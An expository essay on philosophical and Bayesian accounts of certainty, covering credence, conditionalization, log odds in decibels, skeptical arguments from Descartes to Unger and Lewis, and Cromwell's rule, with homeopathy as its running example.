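# Certainty and near-certainty in empirical beliefs

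## What certainty, confidence and probability mean

The word "certain" can describe a person who is completely sure of something or a claim that is beyond reasonable doubt. Philosophers have argued about both kinds of certainty since Plato, who thought certainty belonged to subjects like geometry rather than to the changing world of the senses. The harder cases are empirical claims, which are about how the world happens to be, such as that the Moon will rise tonight, that smoking causes cancer, or that homeopathic remedies work no better than placebo. People often call such claims certain. Probability theory represents confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and it is not obvious how calling a claim certain relates to assigning it a probability.

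Suppose a woman says she is 100% sure that homeopathy, a form of alternative medicine whose remedies are mostly extreme dilutions, does not work. "Work" here means having a specific effect, one beyond that of an identical-looking placebo. Plenty of people feel better after taking either the remedy or the placebo. A friend replies that nobody can be 100% sure of anything. "Approximately 100%, then," she says. The friend may take this as admitting a doubt, while the woman may think she has only changed her wording.

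The physicist Richard Feynman took a view similar to the friend's in a passage in Boston University's *Analects of the Core*, describing scientific knowledge as statements of varying certainty, "some most unsure, some nearly sure, none absolutely certain". But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, pointed out in *Absolute Authority* (2008) that in ordinary conversation "not certain" suggests a specific reason for doubt. If a doctor said after a blood test that it was not absolutely certain that the patient wasn't made of cheese, the patient should find another doctor. A scientist who says something similar means only that the probability is too small to care about but not exactly zero. Yudkowsky half-seriously proposed that scientists say "not infinitely certain" instead. A commenter under the essay suggested that people insist on 100% because they assume that any lower number comes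 with a feeling of doubt, and nobody can go through life feeling doubtful about whether food is necessary.

Someone who claims to be "100% sure" might be describing a feeling, the strength of the evidence, or a numerical probability. The woman's retreat from that claim means something different in each case.

### Being sure, being entitled to be sure, and probability one

Psychological certainty is the state of being completely sure, whether or not there is good reason for it. Baron Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), distinguishes it from being unable to give up a belief. A mother may be unable to give up the belief that her son is innocent of a murder and still be tortured by doubt. Someone who is completely sure of a belief can also give it up after encountering compelling counterevidence.

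A claim is epistemically certain when it is so well supported that one ought to be completely sure of it, whereas psychological certainty is simply being completely sure. Moon's *Certainty* illustrates the difference with two sentences. "Fred is certain that all vaccines are dangerous" can be true even if Fred has no decent evidence, but "It is certain that the bomb went off at noon" can be true only if there is good evidence about the bomb. Moon adopts the philosopher Bob Beddor's view that a claim is epistemically certain for a person exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it. On this account, epistemic certainty depends on a person's evidence, so a claim can be certain for a detective but not yet for a newspaper reader.

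Epistemic certainty is easy to confuse with what Miloud Belkoniene and Jacques-Henri Vollet, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, call objective certainty. A claim is objectively certain if it could not have been false. "All bachelors are unmarried" is objectively certain, but "It is raining in Paris" is not, even during a downpour, because Paris might have been dry. Someone who says that nobody can be sure of an empirical claim because it *could* have been false is relying on the objective notion. But the fact that the streets could have been dry gives a person standing in the rain little reason to doubt that they are wet.

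Probability one is the highest possible degree of belief, and it leaves no probability that the claim is false. It is natural to think of it as certainty in numerical form, though there are cases in which certainty, confidence and probability one each differ from the other two. *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (Williamson 2007) sets out the natural view as a starting point. On that view, someone who gives an event probability one is certain it will occur, and someone who gives it probability zero gives it no weight in any calculation.

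A man may feel no doubt that a homeopathic remedy cured his hay fever, even though his only evidence is one good spring, which doesn't justify his conviction. If he were offered a bet that would win him ten dollars if he is right and lose him his house if he is wrong, he would probably hesitate. If willingness to bet measures his degree of belief, that degree is below one. Belkoniene and Vollet note that most people hesitate in this way even over things they regard as certain. This could mean that he had a doubt all along, or that "sure" in ordinary speech never meant "would stake anything on it". The second explanation seems closer to how people use the word.

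A woman looking at her own hands in good light may have epistemic certainty without probability one or a feeling of certainty. On the view of the philosopher G. E. Moore, what she sees makes it certain that she has hands, although it is logically possible to have the same visual experience without hands. Her evidence therefore leaves a small probability that she has none. If she has also spent the day in a seminar on skepticism and come out rattled, she doesn't feel sure either. The example depends on Moore's view, because philosophers who define epistemic certainty as probability one given the evidence will say it is merely very probable that she has hands. For them, epistemic certainty can exist without the feeling of certainty but not without probability one.

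Statisticians often give a claim probability one without feeling sure of it or having evidence that would entitle them to feel sure. For example, a statistician analyzing a drug trial assumes that every bottle carried the right label. Her model leaves out the possibility of wrong labels, so correct labelling has probability one in her calculation. She makes the assumption to save work. As Reed observes, a premise with probability one lets a reasoner stop tracking the risk that it is false. It is fair to object that this is a working assumption and not what she really believes, but anyone who quotes her final figure also relies on the assumption, usually without noticing.

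Much of what people mean when they say they are sure is what Descartes called *moral certainty*, certainty sufficient for ordinary life. The Latin text of his *Principles of Philosophy* calls things morally certain if they are certain enough to apply in daily life, even though God's absolute power could have made them false. The French version compares them to matters of conduct that people never normally doubt, though they know that these may, strictly speaking, be false. Reed notes that the Latin wording sounds like a lesser grade of epistemic certainty, whereas on the French wording a morally certain belief can turn out false, and it is morally certain because holding it is highly rational. On both wordings, moral certainty is more than a feeling, because a person can feel utterly sure for frivolous reasons.

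The woman who said "approximately 100%" may well have meant moral certainty from the start, in which case she has conceded nothing. The same is true if she was reporting how sure she felt, since she may feel just as sure as before. If she was claiming probability one, she has conceded something, but her friend can't tell from "approximately" whether she now allows one chance in fifty of being wrong or one in a billion.

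### Credence, and what evidence does to it

A person's *credence* in a claim is their degree of belief in it, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked credence to betting. On his account, a person who thinks 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if Berlin is the capital of Germany has a credence of 0.8 that it is.

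Bayesians hold that rational belief follows the rules of probability, which require, among other things, that a person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to one. *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates why with someone who has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. This person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105 to get $100 and is certain to lose $5. One weakness of the argument, which Lin also describes, is that betting is at best an imperfect measure of belief, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse good bets on things they are very confident of.

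It often helps to restate a credence as *odds*, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4:1. A credence before some piece of evidence comes in is a *prior*, and the credence afterwards is a *posterior*. The evidence contributes a single number, the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule in its odds form, which Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, recommends as the easy way into the subject, is then one multiplication:

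posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Imagine a new cold remedy of a kind that seldom works. A doctor puts the odds that it works at 1:5, a credence of one in six, or about 17%. Then a small trial gives a good result. A trial like this one comes out well 60% of the time when the remedy works and 30% of the time when it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Doubling 1:5 gives 2:5. That is two chances for and five against, two out of seven, or about 29%. (Reading 2:5 as two-fifths, 40%, is the usual slip.)

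Counting gives the same answer. Of sixty such remedies, ten work. Good results turn up for six of those ten and for fifteen of the other fifty, so six of the twenty-one good results, or two in seven, come from remedies that work.

Even after this favorable result, the doctor should still think the remedy is probably useless, because one weak trial cannot make up for low starting odds. A second trial of the same strength would raise the odds that it works to 4:5, about 44%, and a third to 8:5, about 62%, provided the trials don't all share a hidden flaw. People who work with very high levels of confidence often prefer log odds, the logarithm of the odds, which turn these multiplications into additions.

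Behind the doctor's change of mind stands a rule that Bayesians call *conditionalization*. Write p for a person's credences before learning something, q for their credences afterwards, and E for everything they learned in between. Then for any claim A:

q(A) = p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E), provided p(E) is not zero

The expression p(A | E) means the old credence in A on the supposition that E is true. The doctor's old credence that the remedy works *and* the trial comes out well was 1/6 × 0.6, or 0.10. The old credence in a good result from any cause was 0.10 + 5/6 × 0.3, or 0.35. Dividing 0.10 by 0.35 gives 0.286, the same 29%. In effect, the rule sets the credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest in proportion until they add to one.

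The division is undisputed arithmetic on one set of credences. Conditionalization adds that tomorrow's credences should equal today's credences conditional on what one learns overnight. Someone could accept all the arithmetic and still break this rule, for instance by looking at the trial and leaving their credences unchanged.

If p(A) is already 1, then p(A and E) equals p(E), and dividing p(A and E) by p(E) always gives 1. *Conditionalization*, a chapter in *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, describes the resulting difficulty that no later learning can lower a credence of one. Someone who is merely completely sure can be talked out of a belief, but someone who gives it probability one and keeps to the rule cannot, whatever the trials show. If "100%" meant probability one, then "approximately" is a large concession even when the gap is tiny, because evidence can now lower the woman's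 credence.

### The claim and the confidence in it

"Approximately 100%" is also ambiguous because it can describe either how sure she is or how often homeopathy fails. Being 99% confident that a remedy never works is different from being confident that it fails 99% of the time.

If a thousand patients take the remedy, someone confident that it fails 99% of the time expects about ten of them to benefit. Someone 99% confident that it never works thinks it almost certain that none will benefit, but allows a 1% chance of being wrong. If being wrong would mean that the remedy works for everybody, the second person's average for the number of patients helped is also ten (1% of a thousand), even though that person predicts that either none or all thousand will benefit. A single well-verified cure would be consistent with the first person's belief but would refute the second person's belief that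 the remedy never works.

Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Infinite Certainty*, comparing beliefs to a map and the world to the territory it depicts. A law of physics may hold without exception anywhere in the history of the universe, and a physicist's confidence in it may still fall short of 100%, because the physicist might have misread the evidence. Yudkowsky says his confidence falls short even for 2 + 2 = 4, because he could have hallucinated or be misremembering everything that convinced him of it.

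The confusion is tempting because a confidence of 99% does involve a frequency. Someone whose confidence is well matched to the facts will be right about 99 of every 100 claims they hold with that confidence. But that frequency is a count of claims on all sorts of subjects, not of patients who recover. So the woman can believe that homeopathy *never* has a specific effect and be slightly less than 100% confident of it. A sweeping claim does need more evidence than a modest one, since it can be false in more ways. That affects how confident she should be, but it gives her no reason to weaken her claim.

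The main disagreement is over whether her confidence must fall short of 100%. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, another Yudkowsky essay, argues for the claim in its title. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey reserved probability one for truths of logic, whereas Williamson holds that whatever a person knows has probability one on that person's evidence, at least for as long as they know it. David Lewis and Beddor trace the problem to the word "certain", whose standards they think shift with the conversation, as the standards for "straight" do between a television antenna and a satellite antenna. They were answering Peter Unger, who argued that the word is absolute and that hardly anything meets its standard.

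## Whether any ordinary belief is certain in the strict sense

Long before Unger, Descartes gave a reason to think that hardly any belief is certain. He imagined a powerful demon who deceives him about everything he sees and touches, and asked what he could still be sure of. Modern versions replace the demon with scientists stimulating a brain in a vat, or with a computer simulation. Applied to a woman looking at a mug on her desk, the argument goes:

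1. A demon or a simulation could give her exactly the experiences she is having now, without there being any mug.
2. So her experiences do not rule out a deception of that kind.
3. Her experiences are the only evidence she has about the mug.
4. A claim is epistemically certain for someone only if that person's evidence rules out every possibility in which the claim is false.
5. So it is not epistemically certain for her that there is a mug on the desk.

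A claim that meets the condition in step 4 is certain in the strict sense. The argument also applies to what she has read about homeopathy, because a demon who can fake a mug can also fake clinical trials.

Some philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers, reply that people who had always lived in a simulation would mean simulated mugs by "mug", so most of their beliefs about mugs would be true. Berry, in *External World Skepticism, Confidence and Psychologism about the Problem of Priors*, avoids this reply with a scenario in which everything beyond a certain distance from you is pea soup, which forms itself into streets and mountains as you approach. In that world Mount Everest doesn't exist, and you couldn't tell this from anything you have seen so far.

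Very few beliefs meet the condition in step 4. Belkoniene and Vollet give as test cases the beliefs that your car is still where you parked it five minutes ago, that the world did not begin five minutes ago, that you are in pain when you have just dropped a hammer on your foot, and that all bachelors are unmarried. On a strict view, only the last two can be certain. Some philosophers doubt that even those are certain, because it seems reasonable to refuse to bet on them if losing would mean the torture of your family.

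A belief can fall short of strict certainty and still deserve extreme confidence. Someone holding one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can't rule out winning, but she is entitled to be almost sure that she'll lose. Berry argues that, similarly, experience's failure to exclude the pea soup gives no reason to think it at all likely. A skeptic who wants to lower people's confidence needs a further premise, perhaps that it is dogmatic to call the pea soup improbable without evidence against it. But anyone who assigns probabilities must call some possibilities improbable in advance. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, whose probabilities add up to one, so at least one combination must start out below one in a thousand. This doesn't prove that the pea soup deserves to be among the improbable possibilities, and Berry accepts that some arbitrariness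 remains.

### Moore and Wittgenstein

G. E. Moore held that he was more certain of some ordinary things than he could be of any premise a skeptic might use against them. On his view, if a set of premises implies that he isn't certain he is wearing clothes, one of the premises must be false. The obvious candidate is step 4, since Moore thought that simply seeing one's hands could make it certain that they were there.

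This is a good reason to reject the skeptic's argument. Step 4 is a theory about what a word requires, and philosophers have had to give up many such theories, whereas few people have turned out to be wrong about whether they were dressed. But Moore's comparison only ranks one claim above another. "I am dressed" could be more certain than every skeptical premise and still fall short of the highest degree of certainty. So Moore offers a case for certainty in a looser sense than the one step 4 describes, but not in the strict sense.

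Moore also said that it would be absurd to accuse him of dogmatism. Unger (1974) made that accusation in *An Argument for Skepticism*. He thought that being absolutely certain of something includes the attitude that no future experience will count as evidence against it. Norman Malcolm, another opponent of skepticism, had said he had this attitude to an ink bottle on his desk. Even if his hand seemed to pass through the bottle, he would not call that evidence that there was no bottle.

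Unger replied with a story in which a voice from nowhere tells you that scientists have induced all the experiences of your life. It predicts that you will fly to a planet whose inhabitants worship you because you have only one mouth, come home to find yourself Secretary-Treasurer of the International Brotherhood of Electricians, and then open up your body and find it stuffed with fried shrimps. Over a couple of months all of this seems to happen, and the voice adds that there have never been any automobiles. Unger asked only whether you should then be a *little* less sure than before that there have been automobiles, not whether you should conclude that the voice is right. If you should be less sure, it is dogmatic to hold now that nothing could ever make you so.

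Malcolm's view is hard to accept. His defenders say that someone who sees an ink bottle is entitled, at that moment, to treat any later experience to the contrary as an illusion. That is plausible if the later experience is one odd sensation in the hand, but much less so if it is two months of accurate predictions. Probability one has the feature Unger objected to, since someone who follows conditionalization can never lower it. But not everyone accepts that certainty requires being unwilling to revise a belief. Douven and Olders, in *Unger's argument for skepticism revisited* (2008), reject all of Unger's arguments for his premises.

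In the notes that became *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a person can doubt one thing only by leaving other things undoubted. A pharmacist who suspects that somebody has swapped the labels on two bottles takes for granted that the bottles existed yesterday and that labels don't change on their own. Wittgenstein compared such claims to hinges, which have to stay put for a door to turn. "The game of doubting itself presupposes certainty," he wrote. On this view, someone who tries to doubt or prove that she has hands, when she hasn't had an accident or anything of the kind, is trying to do something that makes no sense.

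Wittgenstein seems right that nobody can doubt everything at once, but it doesn't follow that whatever a person holds fixed is true. Reed poses a dilemma. A person who can't doubt a claim either has good reasons for being unable to doubt it or has none. If she has none, her certainty is only psychological. If she has good reasons, those reasons make the claim certain, and her inability to doubt it adds nothing. Wittgenstein himself wrote of "the groundlessness of our believing". Hinges, the claims that must stay fixed for inquiry to make sense, would also be no help with homeopathy. People doubt that its remedies are inert and run trials to find out, so that claim doesn't have to stay fixed.

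### Unger on "certain" and "flat"

The possibility of a deceiving demon threatens only epistemic certainty. In his 2025 survey of the field, Moon separates two questions: whether people are often right when they call a claim certain, and whether they are often right when they call a *person* certain. Someone persuaded by the demon argument can answer no to the first and yes to the second, because most people have never thought about the demon and are completely sure that snow is white, even though, on this view, they shouldn't be.

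Unger's book *Ignorance* (1975) argues that ordinary beliefs aren't certain in the strict sense, starting from the word "flat". A flat surface has no bumps at all, so nothing could be flatter. A smooth block of stone looks flat, but a powerful microscope reveals irregularities all over it, and the same goes for nearly everything else people call flat. Unger concluded that almost nothing is flat. He called words like "flat", "straight" and "empty" *absolute terms*. They apply only where something that comes in degrees, such as bumpiness, is completely absent.

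In *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, Stoutenburg reconstructs Unger's test for telling absolute terms from others. "This is very flat" can be reworded as "this is very nearly flat", but "this is very bumpy" can't be reworded as "this is very nearly bumpy", because something nearly bumpy isn't bumpy. "Certain" behaves like "flat". Someone who is more certain of rain than of snow is either certain of rain and not of snow, or closer to being certain of rain than of snow. "Confident" behaves like "bumpy", since a person can be confident of both and more confident of one.

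Being certain requires having no doubt. If the people who say they are certain that there are automobiles really are certain, then nobody could ever be more certain of anything, even of their own existence, than all of these people are of automobiles. Unger found this incredible and concluded that they are not certain.

Unger's 1974 paper breaks the absence of doubt into parts. Someone who is certain is not at all open to new evidence and is also (roughly) not at all reluctant to stake things on the claim. A person can meet either condition without the other, just as a surface can be free of bumps but not flat because it curves. By Unger's standard, a man who thinks that a homeopathic remedy cured his hay fever is not certain if he refuses to look at any trial but would not bet his house on the claim. He is also not certain if he would bet the house today but change his mind tomorrow on slight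 evidence.

As Stoutenburg points out, Unger would deny that people are certain of their ordinary beliefs even if they had nearly perfect reasons for them, because they would still not be completely convinced. His conclusion is less troubling than that of the demon argument, since few people would mind learning that they are slightly less sure that automobiles exist than that they themselves do.

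### Standards that move

David Lewis agreed with Unger that "flat" and "certain" are absolute terms, but thought that most everyday uses of them are true. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) he pointed out that how exact a statement has to be depends on the conversation. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes and not for others. Unger gets people to agree that a desk is flatter than the pavement, and so that the pavement isn't flat. On Lewis's account, anyone who agrees to this has started counting bumps that were too small to matter a moment earlier. The pavement isn't flat by the new standard, but it was flat by the old one. Lewis wrote that "it is no fault in a context that we can move out of it," and on his account Unger has given no reason to think the new standard is the right one.

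Lewis also tried to explain why skeptics seem to win these conversations. A man looking at his cat says that he can't be wrong about where it is. The skeptic then mentions a deceiving demon, a possibility the man can't exclude. It is much easier to bring up a possibility than to get everyone to go back to ignoring it. Lewis admitted that he didn't know why, but he didn't think that a standard was truer because it was harder to leave.

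*New Work for Certainty* (Beddor 2020) develops a theory of certainty in which the standard depends on context, as it does for "straight". A microscopic dent may stop an antenna from counting as straight when engineers are building a satellite, but when someone is repairing a television, an antenna is straight as long as it has no noticeable bend. In both cases "straight" means having no bends of the kind that matter there. Likewise, a claim is certain for a person when her evidence rules out every relevant alternative in which it is false. Someone who hears what sounds like rain isn't certain that it's raining if the noise might be the wind, but she becomes certain by looking out of the window. In an ordinary conversation she doesn't also have to rule out being a brain in a vat, though in a philosophy seminar she might.

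Beddor treats degrees of certainty as probabilities over a set of possibilities that varies with the conversation. Suppose a woman gives one chance in a million to an elaborate hoax about French geography, and Marseille is in France in every other possibility she takes seriously. If the hoax counts, her probability that Marseille is in France is 99.9999%. In most conversations it doesn't count, and her probability is exactly 100%. On this theory she can truthfully say "I'm certain that Marseille is in France" over dinner and decline to say it in a seminar, without having learned anything in between. Beddor also identifies a person's evidence with whatever is certain for that person.

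How far-fetched a possibility is depends on more than its probability. A lottery ticket may have one chance in a million of winning, but the world in which it wins is much like the actual one, except that a few balls fall differently. Belkoniene and Vollet note that, on Beddor's account, it is therefore never certain that a ticket will lose. This fits how people talk, since they will say they are certain where Marseille is but not that they are certain to lose the lottery, even if the odds of being wrong are the same.

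Stoutenburg raises a serious objection to this approach. A man says he is sure his car is parked behind his apartment, then hears that someone may have towed it within the last hour. He stops being sure, and he also thinks he shouldn't have been sure a minute ago. If the standard had merely gone up, his earlier remark would have been fine. Beddor acknowledges that people tend to judge earlier claims by their present standards, and suggests that a defender could let the standard depend on whoever is doing the judging. But the example favors the objector, because cars do get towed, so the possibility was arguably relevant all along. People who hear about Descartes's demon don't usually take back their earlier claims to be sure.

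Reed's objection is more fundamental. People wanted certainty because they could rely on a certain belief in any context, whatever doubts anyone raised. A belief that is certain only until someone mentions a deceiving demon doesn't offer that, and Reed thinks it looks more like moral certainty, which is good enough for most purposes. This seems right, but it is an objection to calling such a belief certain in the strict sense, which Lewis and Beddor can concede because their claim is about what people usually mean by the word.

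Unger could also reply that "I'm certain that Marseille is in France" is false but useful, because the speaker is close enough to certain for the purpose at hand. People likewise accept "I'll be there in a minute" from a friend who means a little while, or a teacher calling a wobbly figure on the board a square, though both statements are false. Moon thinks that choosing between this and the contextualist view requires settling deeper questions in the philosophy of language. Beddor calls it a desperate move to say that most ordinary claims to certainty are false, and Stoutenburg, who is sympathetic to Unger, admits that the view still needs an account of why so many plain falsehoods are appropriate things to say. Unger himself had given up his absolutist view by 1984. The contextualist account leaves less to explain, and it seems the better account of the everyday word "certain". On either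 view, it isn't certain by the most demanding standard that Marseille is in France.

### Whether knowing requires being certain

Unger also argued that people know hardly anything, because they know only what they are certain of and are certain of hardly anything. His evidence that knowledge requires certainty was that "I know it's raining, but I'm not certain of it" sounds like a contradiction.

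Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, agrees that "I know that p, but I'm not certain that p" sounds bad, but shows that similar sentences don't. Someone can say of a cautious man named John that he knows Bush is a Republican, though he is only somewhat certain of it. That isn't obviously false, whereas "John knows that Bush is a Democrat, though Bush isn't a Democrat" is. Stanley also points out that it sounds redundant to say that you know Bill came to a party and then add that he really came, because knowing something implies that it is true. If you add instead that you are certain he came, the remark sounds fine, and the addition seems to tell the listener something more.

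An example that goes back to Colin Radford involves a nervous student who is asked when a battle took place. He hesitates but gives the right date, which he once read and half remembers. The examiner may well say that he knew it all along, but nobody would say that he was certain.

Unger held that "He knows it's a Cadillac, but he's not absolutely certain" sounds acceptable only because we use "know" loosely. He argued that stressing the verb brings out its literal meaning, so "He actually *knows* it's a Cadillac, but he's not absolutely certain" sounds wrong. Stanley replied, according to a listener's blog post, *Stressing "know"*, that stress changes what the word means. After the 2004 election, a disappointed voter could say "I *knew* that Kerry was going to win". Kerry lost, so the voter can't have known it in the usual sense and means that he was certain. Beddor adds that "know for certain"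 is stronger than "know" in English, and that the corresponding phrases are also stronger in Italian, Romanian, Korean and Japanese, among other languages. It would be odd for so many languages to have the longer phrase if it added nothing to the meaning.

The evidence is less clear for epistemic certainty. Stanley grants that "John knows that Bush is president, though it's not certain that he is" sounds as bad as the first-person version. He explains this by a rule that people should assert only what is certain. Anyone who says that John knows something is also vouching for it, so adding that it isn't certain takes back what they just said. They aren't vouching for John's own confidence, which is why the remark about the cautious man is acceptable. This explanation covers all the examples, but the rule is open to dispute. Reed cites experiments by John Turri in which ordinary speakers judged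 assertions by whether the person making them knew they were true, not by whether they were certain.

Beddor has a separate argument that doesn't need the rule. The nervous student has a good memory but could reasonably doubt it, so it isn't true that he ought to be completely sure of the date. If an epistemically certain claim is one that a person ought to be completely sure of, then the student knows the date even though it isn't epistemically certain for him. Together, these cases make it more likely than not that knowledge requires neither kind of certainty. A person can concede that she isn't strictly certain that homeopathy fails without conceding that she doesn't know it.

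### "Approximately certain" and "approximately flat"

On Unger's view, "approximately certain" works like "approximately flat". An approximately flat tabletop is close to flat but isn't flat. Someone who goes from "certain" to "approximately certain" has replaced a false statement with a true one, and her state of mind may not have changed. Since hardly anything is certain, hardly anyone could be more than approximately certain. The qualification would apply equally to automobiles, so the listener learns nothing special about homeopathy from it.

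For a contextualist, whether an ordinary belief is certain depends on the conversation. If a builder tells a client that the new floor is "approximately flat", the client will look for a bump, because a good floor counts as flat by the standard for floors. Similarly, "I'm approximately certain that homeopathy doesn't work" can suggest a relevant possibility that it does, such as a well-run trial with an unexplained result. If the speaker is only allowing for the possibility of a deceiving demon, "certain" would be true and less misleading. But if her friend has already raised that possibility, the standard is higher and "approximately certain" is accurate.

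Moore would have seen no need to call a belief "nearly" certain when the person knows it to be true. It is hard to see what "nearly" could mean for Wittgenstein's hinges, since a person does not hold a hinge because she has a great deal of evidence for it, and so her evidence cannot fall slightly short.

We can easily specify how close an "approximately flat" floor is to flat by giving the height of its largest bump in thousandths of an inch. The usual measure of how close a belief is to certain is a probability.

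## How near-certainty is measured, and why zero and one behave differently

Percentages are hard to compare near 100%. Someone whose confidence goes from 99.99% to 99.999% has moved by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but she now expects one mistake in every 100,000 claims of that kind instead of one in 10,000. Evidence strong enough to justify that change would take somebody else from 50% to 91%.

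Log odds make this easier to see. Log odds in decibels are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, ten to one is 10, a hundred to one is 20 and a thousand to one is 30. A claim that is more likely false than true has negative log odds, so odds of 1:100 are −20 decibels. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended thinking about probability on this scale, and Yudkowsky adopted it from him in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*.

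| Credence | Chance of being wrong | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1:1 | 0 decibels |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99:1 | about 20 decibels |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999:1 | about 40 decibels |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 999,999:1 | about 60 decibels |
| 100% | none | 1:0 | infinite |

Measured in log odds, 99% and 99.9999% are 40 decibels apart, as far as 50% is from 99.99%, though most people would round both to 100% in conversation.

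### Equal steps need equal evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes's rule into an addition:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The amount a piece of evidence adds to a person's log-odds depends on its likelihood ratio, not on where the person started. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 always adds 20 decibels. It moves someone at −40 decibels from one chance in 10,000 to about one in 100, and someone at +40 from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

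The doctor with the cold remedy began at odds of 1:5, or −7 decibels, and each good trial doubled the odds, adding 3 decibels. It takes nine independent good trials to get past 99%, sixteen to get past 99.99% and twenty-three to get past 99.9999%, so each step between those rows of the table takes seven more trials. In percentages, the first nine trials seem to provide nearly all the evidence, and the last seven add less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

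Yudkowsky compares the gap between 50.2% and 50.3% with the gap between 99.99% and 99.999%. The first gap is about eleven times as large in percentage points, but it represents less than 0.02 decibels of evidence, while the second represents 10.

No number of good trials gets the doctor to 100%, because each adds a finite number of decibels and 100% is infinitely many decibels away. This is true even starting from 99.99%, which is very close to 100% as a percentage. A commenter on *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* worked out that a computer with a billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, makes 10²⁴ switches in about twelve days, commonly without a single error. If one switch in that many fails, the log odds of any particular switch failing are −240 decibels. A claim at +240 decibels would need 24 nines to write out as a decimal, and it would still be infinitely far from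 certain.

A single observation can sometimes seem to move a credence all the way to zero or one. Suppose a conjuror owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and an onlooker thinks the conjuror has picked one at random to toss. After ten heads in a row, the odds that it is the two-headed coin have gone from 1:2 to 512:1. Then the coin lands tails, which a two-headed coin can't do, so the onlooker's credence that it is two-headed drops to zero and the credence that it is fair rises to one.

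The step is infinite because the onlooker assumed there was no chance of seeing a tail if the coin was two-headed, which is a bad assumption at a conjuring show. If the onlooker allows one chance in a thousand that the conjuror swaps coins or that a trick of the light makes a head look like a tail, the tail provides only about 27 decibels of evidence, and after ten heads and a tail the onlooker should be about evenly divided. A person who follows conditionalization can reach a credence of one in a claim only if she already gave probability zero to getting her evidence while the claim was false.

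### Why a credence of zero or one never moves

Conditionalization never changes a credence of exactly zero or one. This holds for any evidence the person learns, provided their earlier credence in that evidence was greater than zero.

1. Take a claim A with p(A) = 0. "A and E" can be true only when A is true, so it can't be more probable than A. Therefore p(A and E) = 0.
2. Conditionalization gives q(A) = p(A and E) / p(E), which is zero divided by a positive number. Therefore q(A) = 0.

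The credence is still zero, so the same argument applies to every later piece of evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that the odds form gives the same result, because odds of 0:1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0:1.

Suppose a large and apparently careful trial finds that a homeopathic remedy easily beats placebo. Two readers agree that the trial was certain to find this if the remedy works. They also agree that if it doesn't work, only fraud or a serious blunder could explain the result, and they put the chance of that at one in a thousand. The trial therefore gives both of them 30 decibels of evidence that the remedy works.

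The first reader had given the remedy a one-in-a-million chance of working, or −60 decibels. After this trial she is at −30 decibels, or about one in a thousand, and she still thinks that somebody cheated or made a mistake. If an unrelated team then gets the same result, she is at 0 decibels, or even odds. A third such trial takes her to 30 decibels, or 99.9%.

The second reader had given it no chance. After three trials he is certain that three unrelated teams all cheated or blundered, although beforehand he would have called that a one-in-a-billion coincidence. He follows the rule exactly, but the rule only scales up possibilities that started with some chance, and the only explanations of the results he had given any chance were cheating and blunders.

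The proof requires p(E) to be above zero. If someone observes a thing she had given probability zero, the formula involves dividing by zero and so doesn't give her a new credence. The proof also applies only to people who change their credences by conditionalization. In *Absolute Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines God descending from the clouds to tell a believer that all of her religion is true except for the Virgin Birth. If this would change her mind, he says, her probability for the Virgin Birth was never exactly one. That is right if she is a perfect Bayesian. If she isn't, she may have had a credence of one and then sensibly stopped conditionalizing when she met God.

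### Cromwell's rule

The laws of probability allow the second reader's zero. His credences add up correctly, and nobody could sell him a set of bets on which he was sure to lose. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought this was a gap and proposed an extra axiom, which he called Cromwell's rule. When a quantity can take only a finite number of values, no value should have probability zero. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who was camped outside Edinburgh in 1650 when he asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken", hoping to talk it out of supporting the future Charles II (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*).

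Lindley's most famous example of the rule, reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, is that people should leave a little probability, even just one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, he wrote, "an army of astronauts returning with samples of the said cheese" would not change their minds.

Lindley's 1980 paper has an example in which a probability of zero is easy to miss. A scientist watches a long string of ones and zeros and assumes that each digit is like the toss of a fair coin. The first hundred digits are all zeros. Asked for the probability that the next digit is a one, the scientist says a half, and would say the same after a million zeros. The scientist can't learn that the source is biased, because assuming a fair coin, though it looks modest and open-minded, gave probability zero to every other bias the source could have.

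Instead of assuming a particular bias, a scientist predicting a sequence of zeros and ones can allow any bias and estimate it from the data. But if the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, he will find that about half are ones and still give a probability of one half for the next digit, even though the pattern is clear. He could let each digit depend on the one before, which handles alternation but not the repeating pattern 0, 1, 1, because there a one is sometimes followed by a one and sometimes by a zero. Each richer model fixes the last failure but leaves another. Lindley concluded that a scientist may work with a simple model as long as he gives it a probability near one, but not exactly one, and is ready to drop it when the data look strange.

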